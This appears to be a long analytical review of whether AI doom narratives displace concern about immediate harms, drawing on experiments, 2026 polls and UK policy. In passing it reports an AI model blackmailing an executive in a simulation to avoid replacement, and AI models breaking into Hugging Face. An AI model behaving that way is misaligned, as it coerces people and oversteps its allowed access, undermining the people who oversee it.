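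Rating scales also let people avoid choosing between risks. Suppose a man rates his concern about deepfakes 8 out of 10 and about extinction 4. After a week of doom headlines, he still rates deepfakes 8 but rates extinction 9. If he has time to write only one letter to his representative, it will now be about extinction. Critics would call that displacement, but comparing his two deepfake ratings would not reveal it.

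Asking people to rank the risks would come closer to such a choice. Hoes and Gilardi list rankings by impact among their measures, and they added rankings by likelihood in the second experiment. They dropped both from the third, and the article includes no results for either. It also includes no results for questions about signing a petition for responsible AI development or supporting AI policies, which would have shown whether headlines affected what people were willing to do.

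A wholesale change of order is unlikely, because existential risks were still rated well below immediate harms, on average, for capability and likelihood. A shift of a quarter of a point would mainly change the choice of people who had rated the two close together. Extinction also came last in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did force a choice, though that test compared how persuasive messages were, not how much people worried about each risk.

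Rating risks and choosing among them can still produce quite different rankings. In the survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 20th out of 24 risks by severity but 8th when experts picked the three that concerned them most. Part of the gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could pick their three concerns from the whole list. Experts may also have reasons for concern that a severity scale leaves out, such as how often a harm occurs in their own work.

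### Headlines and ordinary life

The control group read nothing, so the comparison measures the effect of adding five headlines about existential risk to a person's day. In one respect this design favors doom headlines, because in a newspaper with limited space they might replace five headlines about immediate harms. The right comparison for that case is between the doom group and the group that read about immediate harms. Mowshowitz thought, from the published chart, that doom headlines had raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines on those harms had. If that is right, even replacing one set with the other would not have lowered concern in this experiment, though readers of the doom headlines would still have learned less about any particular deepfake or hiring system.

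The effect might grow over years of such headlines as the stories become familiar, or fade as readers get bored. National polls from the weeks of extinction warnings in September 2026 reflect longer exposure, but they lack a comparable group of people who missed the warnings. A headline is also a poor substitute for a film or a legend, because it has no characters or ending and cannot leave a person with a lifelong picture of a robot with red eyes.

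The participants were also members of the public, so the results do not show how such headlines affect editors' or legislators' decisions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, distinguishes distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the groups that lobby for policy. The headline experiments tested only the first kind. Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but abandoned it before Hoes and Gilardi published, and he now doubts that either kind has occurred.

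In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her cautious wording leaves open whether such discussion sometimes does distract people. It summarizes the evidence better than the article's title, which says without qualification that existential risk narratives do not distract.

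The conclusion also covers only the effect of doom headlines on concern about immediate harms. A reader of Mowshowitz's article pointed out that talk of immediate harms might still reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this with the group that read about immediate harms, but their article gives coefficients only for doom headlines.

### Longer readings in 2026

No team appears to have repeated these experiments by December 2026. The nearest later test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examined whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it as if it were human. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that such language may contribute to misplaced fear by making speculative machine minds vivid, but calls for evidence.

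Hou and colleagues gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most opinions. A single article with careless wording such as "think" therefore probably doesn't mislead many people, although reading such articles for years might.

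Another 97 people read a "doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The evidence for both changes was very strong. Readers of the neutral articles became slightly more positive on both questions.

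The packet did not change the readers' average answer to six questions about whether AI would match or replace human workers. The data were about seven times as likely if the packet had no effect as if it had one. This is mild evidence against distraction, since job loss is an immediate harm. But the questions were about whether AI would outperform doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, and whether people would want it to, not whether they feared for their jobs.

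The experiment also tested for something close to misdescription by asking participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer false information. If stories of scheming machines lead people to blame the machine, developers should have moved down the ranking after participants read the doomsday packet, which described blackmail by a chatbot. The evidence favoured no change for users or developers, and was inconclusive for the AI system. None of the harms in the survey involved a machine acting against instructions, so participants might judge a break-in by an AI agent differently.

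Hou and colleagues found no clear change in worry about loss of control, but they used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition, and the later ones were more extreme. Before the reading, for example, people judged whether humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they judged whether humans may become unable to turn it off. Average agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 among doomsday readers, by 0.29 and 0.41 in the two groups that read about language models, and by about 0.7 in those that read about recommendation systems. The smaller fall among doomsday readers suggests that the reading did make them more afraid of losing control, and that the change in statements hid this effect.

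A live event can shift opinions too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

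The speaker measured the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to hear it, without a control group. Some may also have felt pressure to agree. Even so, the contrast between newcomers and experts fits what Evensen and colleagues observed about climate change, that familiarity makes opinions more stable. Kestin and Soares asked nothing about immediate harms, so we can't tell whether people who left convinced that AI would probably kill everybody cared more about deepfakes or much less.

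### Frightening pictures and hopeful messages

Critics often blame film images for the public's idea of AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested such images on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Participants read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a sentence saying that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Some also saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, of friendly robots, or of the Terminator and the Marvel villain Ultron, while the rest saw no pictures.

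The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. People who read the hopeful sentence supported AI slightly more than those who read the frightening one, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no such sentence. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest (2.22) when the frightening text came with the film villains and highest (2.70) when the hopeful text came with the voice assistants.

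A picture of the Terminator therefore seems to strengthen the message of the text it accompanies, but does not convey that message by itself. Putting a red-eyed robot above an article on biased hiring software may do less damage than critics fear, although the experiment did not test that combination. It measured support for developing, funding or banning AI, not which harms people feared. The frightening sentence mentioned both disrupted lives and the end of humanity, so the experiment cannot separate immediate harms from existential ones.

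Hopeful messages about AI may deserve more suspicion than alarming ones. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation, and more supportive of government subsidies to help people and firms adopt AI. Promises of salvation could distract people in this way. The doom headlines tested by Hoes and Gilardi did not make immediate harms seem less serious as consistently.

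### A reading test on experts

If a few pages can change the public's opinions, they might also change those of specialists, who have more influence over research and policy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Each read one of four texts. The first was an extract from Stuart Russell's essay on King Midas and badly chosen objectives. The second was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The control was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

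The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after the reading, including that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. They became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the three warnings did no better than the control. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant dismissed a reading as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

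Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only large differences. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those who did may have had unusually firm opinions. The result is still a reason to doubt that another frightening essay will change the direction of a research field. Many experts already had a settled view of AI when they began the survey, either as a tool that people control or as an agent that people might not control.

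Field's survey provides little evidence about displacement among experts because none of its nine statements covered bias, misinformation or surveillance, but some of the written answers touch on it. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert answered that the most pressing current danger was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the misconception was that catastrophe comes only from rogue AI, when it could also come from damage to society that accumulates slowly. Both complained that the popular story misdescribes the danger, but neither said that people worry too much.

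### Stories that widen the list of harms

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used short stories about particular products, such as a tool that estimates a patient's stress during therapy, rather than stories about runaway machines. They asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of a health application. One group started straight away. A second group first read stories in which an application helped or harmed somebody, and a third also discussed the stories with simulated experts on a chat platform.

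The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, three types made up 79% of the answers: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The groups with stories spread their answers more widely. Cultural harms, political and civic harms, and violence that technology makes easier came up only in the group that had both stories and discussion. One participant said the story had drawn attention to negative aspects "which we usually ignore".

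Zhao and colleagues measured this spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero if every answer falls into one category and rises as the answers spread more evenly across categories. The maximum for 17 categories is about 4.1. An entropy value can be converted into the number of equally common categories that would produce it.

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common harms |
|---|---|---|
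| No stories | 2.33 | 5 |
| Stories only | 2.93 | 8 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13 |

The stories made people notice more kinds of harm, which is the opposite of what a critic of AI stories might expect. People also noticed more kinds of benefit, and the entropy for benefits rose from 2.41 to 3.87. But the stories were about the product that participants had to assess, whereas viewers of a film about a machine uprising get no hint that a stress monitor might misread patients from another culture. The study supports telling better stories about immediate harms, but it doesn't show that popular AI stories are harmless.

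The study was also small, and most participants had technical backgrounds. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately on how to classify the harms. Some participants may have repeated harms from the stories or the simulated experts, which would show learning rather than imagination. Entropy measures only the variety of harms, not their importance. A patient might be better off with a designer who thinks hard about privacy than with one who lists 13 harms and prevents none.

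A similar method could test the effect of doom stories. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) gave each participant one of 24 scenarios about an invented AI tool. Some versions described only how people used the tool, and others also described a failure. Participants then wrote down a possible consequence, judged how likely it was, and said who should deal with the harms of generative AI. If a new study first showed some participants *The Terminator* and others a film without robots, comparing their answers would show whether *The Terminator* led people to overlook ordinary failures or to blame the tool for its makers' decisions.

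## News coverage and public opinion during the warnings of September 2026

Outside experiments, people encounter most of their stories about AI in the news, so it matters which stories journalists tell. Roe and Perkins (2023) studied British news headlines about AI from the early months of the ChatGPT boom and found that warnings of danger were a prominent theme. But such warnings can include headlines about pupils cheating with a chatbot as well as headlines about human extinction, and only the latter are stories of doom.

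Headlines are also a poor guide to what articles cover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) would count as an extinction story under any scheme, yet it ends by pointing out that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, devotes much of the article to electricity prices and local opposition to data centres. Both pieces are about the public's reaction to the warnings, which makes them more likely than most to mention both kinds of risk, so they don't represent the press as a whole. But a researcher who counted only headlines would classify both as being only about extinction. Counting paragraphs would be fairer, and would also identify long articles about doom that barely mention bias.

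### From a resignation to calls for a slowdown

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a passage in which he added that senior people soften their language for the press but express fear in private.

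Coxon's argument was narrower than most summaries of it. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

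The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who was joining OpenAI to work on safety, had long expected AI to develop gradually enough to be made safe. He said he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

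On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would fall far short of extinction but would pass the 100-billion-dollar threshold that Saeri and colleagues used for a catastrophe. Amodei was extrapolating from a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face. On Sunday President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and that he wanted America to stay ahead of China.

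Within five days, coverage had moved from the odds of extinction to inspection and regulation. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals. Outside evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. Governments would start with an agreement against narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They would then seek shared testing of models before release, and after that a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Evaluators with this access could study a chatbot's effect on teenagers as easily as its attempts to escape, but the proposals mainly concerned the most advanced models and the worst outcomes.

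### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Sharma's warning that the world was in peril was hardly milder than Coxon's message.

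Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had meanwhile turned against data centres. Several pollsters date the change to February and March 2026, when an even split became majority opposition. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre in their area. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about 130 billion dollars, in the first quarter of 2026.

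If this is right, an immediate harm helped the extinction story reach an audience. Critics of doom stories usually argue that such stories draw attention away from immediate harms. Both could be true, since people who became interested in AI because of their electricity bills could then forget the bills. But the explanation does make it harder to treat the two worries as rivals from the start. It is also only one of several explanations that fit. Between February and September, the models became much more capable, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about pacing development. Hubinger, a serving manager, also replied in public that the later warning was correct, while Sharma's warning received no comparable reply.

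Coxon's warning may also have spread through what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence for it. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so we can infer very little from the number of views about whether Coxon was right. We can't infer how many people he convinced either, since a view on X may be someone scrolling past.

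### The same question in March and September

The best before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, puts it at 53%. The share expecting more good was 34% in both 2026 polls.

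A fall of two points is too small to interpret. The March poll had 1,397 respondents, and if September's had about as many, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. The 11-point rise is larger than chance would plausibly explain, and all of it came before Coxon resigned.

The share of people who expected AI to harm them in daily life hardly changed, which is mild evidence against the idea that worry about extinction displaces worry about ordinary harms. If three weeks of extinction talk had made ordinary harms seem trivial, the share should have fallen. The result is equally mild evidence against Mowshowitz's view that worries about AI reinforce one another, since on that view the share should have risen. However, the question covers every kind of daily harm at once, so someone who was thinking of deepfakes in March and of rogue agents in September could have given the same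 answer both times.

### Bad people or bad machines

In the September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

Since 73 and 52 add up to 125, at least 25% of adults must have said both that they were concerned about human survival and that they were more worried about people than about machines. The fears of a great many Americans in September were therefore closer to Wegener's film, where a jealous assistant sends the golem after a rival, than to the story of a golem that goes on a rampage.

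The question asked about harm to humanity and separated misuse from loss of control. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with an obedient chatbot fits the first answer, and respondents could have been thinking of next week or of 2040 under either one, so the 52% shouldn't be read as people worried about immediate harms. Critics can fairly cite the result against the claim that the runaway machine dominates public fears about AI, but it doesn't show that the public ranks fraud and biased software above catastrophe.

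CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It also describes them as optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that AI may take jobs, so people evidently held these hopes and fears at the same time.

### What people wanted done

Answers about policy depended heavily on the options pollsters offered. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults in which 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause in development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS's headline finding was also that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop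 it. Many people who agree with a proposed pause would probably choose a milder option if they had one.

Landymore's headline overstates the *Politico* result and is an example of the coverage that critics complain about. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Someone who sees a moderate chance of a disaster need not be terrified, and may rarely think about it.

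The polls are also relevant to the charge that the warnings were a diversion. Only 26% in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders were issuing them as a marketing stunt, yet 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It seems that many people distrust the executives but still worry about the danger. This is sensible, because a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain from it.

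In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Discouraged people who had given up would presumably not care about standards, but some supporters may not have expected to get them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a summary of a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reports that 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI.

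For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press story on that poll, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota. He worried most about job losses, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running up and down a motorway day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, said that people relate to it, and added that he could do nothing to control where AI ended up. The film had not displaced his worry about work. It may have added to his sense of helplessness, or he may already have felt helpless about the trucks.

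### Jobs, data centres and children

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers, so at least six in ten must have said both. Most also rated minimising environmental harm as highly important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

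Respondents gave ratings, as on Hoes and Gilardi's scales, so they didn't have to choose between risks. But the result rules out a crude version of the distraction hypothesis, in which three weeks of talk about extinction leaves people indifferent to jobs.

Concern about jobs had been high for months. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs. In mid-May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less positive this year after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about its effect on jobs. These figures cannot be compared with AP-NORC's eight in ten to show a trend, because the earlier polls were about what AI would do to jobs and AP-NORC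 asked what the government should do about it. Someone could become less worried about losing a job and still think that workers deserve protection.

The warnings seemed most likely to displace attention from data centres, given the timing that Lennard found suspicious. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that in March 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, and most opponents gave electricity costs or water use as a reason. A month after Coxon's post, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that data centres had taken a prominent role in major races before the midterm elections. The issue therefore remained prominent after the warnings, although it might have been more prominent without them.

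Misinformation and children hardly appear in the headline results of these polls, so concern about either could have dropped without anyone noticing. The best evidence in the Associated Press story is one science teacher in Utah, Stephanie Stewart, who uses AI to prepare her lessons and wants the government to protect children, teenagers and privacy. On misinformation, AP-NORC measured exposure more than worry. It found that 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. With that many people who might receive a wrong answer from a chatbot before an election, there is good reason to ask how much they worry about it.

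### Tempting comparisons

Several pairs of figures look like trends and mostly are not.

| Subject | Earlier figure | Later figure | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | None in the wording |
| AI is moving too fast | 59% (Fox News, January 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, September 2026) | Different pollsters and samples |
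| Concern about AI | 80% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 73% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | First about AI in general, then about human survival |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (YouGov, 2023) | 61% (YouGov, 2026) | Three years apart |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (YouGov, 2023) | 44% (YouGov, 2026) | Three years apart |

The Fox News figure, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes from a survey of voters, while AP-NORC interviewed adults in general. That difference and the two organisations' different methods could explain the entire apparent rise of five points. The third row is more misleading, because a careless reader could conclude that the warnings made people less concerned.

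The last two rows come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. They cannot isolate the effect of September, but they suggest that warnings alone do not make everyone more afraid. Conservatives' concern did not change over three years of extinction statements, resignations and television interviews. Perhaps they heard fewer of the warnings than liberals did, or had less trust in the people who gave them.

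The size of the party gap also depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. AP-NORC found a similar gap on speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly. But the two parties gave similar answers on keeping AI under human control.

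### A September without warnings

Measuring the effect of the warnings would require knowing what Americans would have said at the end of September if Coxon had resigned quietly. Quinnipiac's repeated question is compatible with opposite conclusions. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by about one point a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 61% by the end of September, but the actual figure was 53%. A critic could say that the eight-point gap shows the warnings drew worry away from daily life. A defender could argue that the rise had already ended by the summer, and that the figure would have slipped to 50% without the warnings.

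The defender's account seems more natural, since opinions seldom move in one direction at a steady rate for long. But the two polls were six months apart, and much besides the warnings happened in between. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Governors of both parties, including Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict data centres they had earlier welcomed. In September itself, oil prices rose, chip shares fell and an election campaign was under way. Trump's dismissal of the fears also reached many of the people who heard the warnings, so the polls reflect the combined effect of both. AP-NORC, at least, finished its interviews the day before the White House accord of 29 September, so the accord cannot have influenced its results.

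Nearly all of this evidence is also American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in the week of the warnings. But the political setting was different there, because Trump's reply did not come from the country's own head of government and British voters had no midterm elections coming.

Better evidence would come from interviewing the same people twice, as Evensen and colleagues did with climate change, and from making them choose their biggest concern. RealClearPolling describes a poll from early 2026 in which respondents chose their biggest concern as AI improves, with 29% picking higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. If the list had included extinction and the pollster had asked the same people again in October, the answers would have shown which of those worries, if any, extinction had replaced.

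## Whether laws, government attention and funding shifted

Governments have to choose which AI risks to spend their limited time on. Voters can worry about both extinction and electricity bills, and most pollsters don't make them choose between the two. A parliamentary committee that meets for two hours a week over 30 weeks has 60 hours. If it spends 20 of them on superintelligence, it has 40 left for everything else, however strongly its members feel about deepfakes. An institution can therefore neglect a harm that its members still care about.

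Such limits can change. A minister who fears one danger from AI may persuade the finance ministry to pay for new staff, and some of those staff may work on other dangers. The new work is more likely to displace other work when its staff or money come from an existing team, so it helps to know where they came from.

### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the risks governments discuss. They sorted the risks described in 167 papers on large AI models into 14 categories, according to whether the harm fell on individuals, society or the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination, whereas two leading international efforts, they write, gave priority to speculative catastrophes.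 The efforts were Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023 and the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks among the G7 group of rich democracies.

Their review supports the claim about research well. The claim about governments is less well supported, because they did not count agenda items, speaking time or staff. A gap in government attention could also be older than the talk of extinction. If ministers never took much interest in biased software, they would have left it off the agenda anyway.

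*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, still treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It does show that speculation can reach the political agenda, citing the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Neither example shows that speculation displaced another subject from the agenda.

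### What Grunewald measured in 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald complained that both sides made their claims without looking for evidence. He worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the people who worry about existential risk. He looked for evidence in new policies, Google searches, the followers of prominent critics on X, and grants.

His main evidence on policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered immediate harms as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, electoral interference and deepfakes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its provisions on both bias and the most powerful models. The change of president set back work on both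 problems more than attention to either one seems to have set back work on the other.

Grunewald estimated how searches for 14 subjects, people and organisations changed with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, searches for Emily Bender, a critic, rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, rose by 0.3. Searches for two subjects fell, copyright by 0.3 and "AI ethics" by 0.1. He could not distinguish the other ten effects from zero. A critic who goes on television to rebut an extinction story may become better known without viewers learning much about the harms she studies. For the same reason, people may not have learned much about those harms even though critics' followings on X grew at least as fast during the wave of extinction stories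 as before.

Most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI, however, and Grunewald admitted that his model left out other influences. Trippenbach and colleagues found a later rise in searches for "AI regulation", but it followed reports of suicides, not warnings of extinction.

His funding figures cover the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major supporters of groups that work on immediate harms. The grants he lists for 2021 and 2023 add up to these totals.

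| Recipient | Grants made in 2021 | Grants made in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million | $1.83 million |
| AI for the People | $0.50 million | $0.35 million |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $2.00 million | $1.10 million |
| All three | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

The total rose by about 7%, although two of the three groups received less. Many of the grants last two to five years, so a group may have received less in a given year only because an earlier grant was still running. Foundations can also take months to decide, and Grunewald accepted that a change of mood in spring 2023 might not have reached them by autumn. The figures make an immediate collapse unlikely but give little evidence either way about a slow decline.

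Later funding announcements do not suggest a decline either. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. In October 2025, a coalition of ten, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years for AI that serves people, under the name Humanity AI. These totals can include money that the foundations would have spent anyway, and nobody knows whether they would have promised more if no one had raised the risk of extinction.

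### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain's summit at Bletchley Park is the clearest case of an agenda that put catastrophic risks first, because the organisers said in advance what they were leaving out. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited attendance to about 100 people and the main discussion to loss of control and misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international talks and to each country's own policies.

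Two days before the AI Summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade union federations, Amnesty International and academics, sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They objected that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan. They also thought that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

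Sunak's defence resembled Huw Price's argument for examining unlikely disasters. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak said existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over for now, but the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised.

The summit's declaration covers both immediate harms and catastrophic risks, but it sets out a plan only for the catastrophic risks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, names fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and affirms the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. Its programme of future work concerns the most advanced models and includes shared research on their risks, safety tests, and policies based on the results.

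The discussions had a similar balance. Of the four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with AI's effects on society, including elections, crime and global inequality. The UK government (2023) reported that the roundtable on society concluded that AI was "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". A researcher who counted discussions of extinction by searching the summaries for "existential" would wrongly include this one, which was about immediate harms.

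Grunewald regarded the Bletchley summit as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the evidence against it from the executive order. He argued that an environmental summit can reasonably discuss climate change rather than litter because countries can deal with litter by themselves. The comparison works for a council's benefits software, but less well for a hiring program that one company sells in 40 countries or a deepfake that a person in one country makes of someone in another.

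Leaving a subject to other forums also helps only if they take it up. The British government listed the Hiroshima process among efforts already addressing other harms, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues accuse that process of concentrating on catastrophe. If they are right, each forum could have assumed that another was dealing with discrimination.

*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) suggests a reason for the agenda other than fear. Countries may find it easier to agree on vague long-term risks than on misinformation or copyright, where their interests already conflict. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration, and it is hard to imagine them endorsing a detailed one on surveillance. So the alternative to Bletchley may have been a summit without China, or no summit, rather than two days on biased algorithms. In that case, the summit itself did not take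 time away from immediate harms, though the months British officials spent preparing it might have.

### What the Lords found inside government

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) looked at those officials. It warned that fears about existential risk must not distract policymakers, partly because of what had happened to staff and budgets during 2023.

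That year the government set up a taskforce, partly to widen the use of AI in public services and strengthen British AI capabilities. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. The work on public services and British capabilities went back to the ministry. In the same period the government disbanded its AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The minister responsible, Viscount Camrose, said the government needed to be more agile and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

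Dealing with immediate harms fell mainly to existing regulators, such as those for equality, privacy and broadcasting. In March 2023 the government had promised central teams to support them. In late November, regulators who gave evidence to the committee did not seem to know what had become of these teams. The teams turned out to have 23 staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would deal with a discriminatory hiring program, had no AI governance specialists or data scientists. It wanted some but lacked the money. The committee concluded that the slow progress on the central teams reflected "prioritisation choices".

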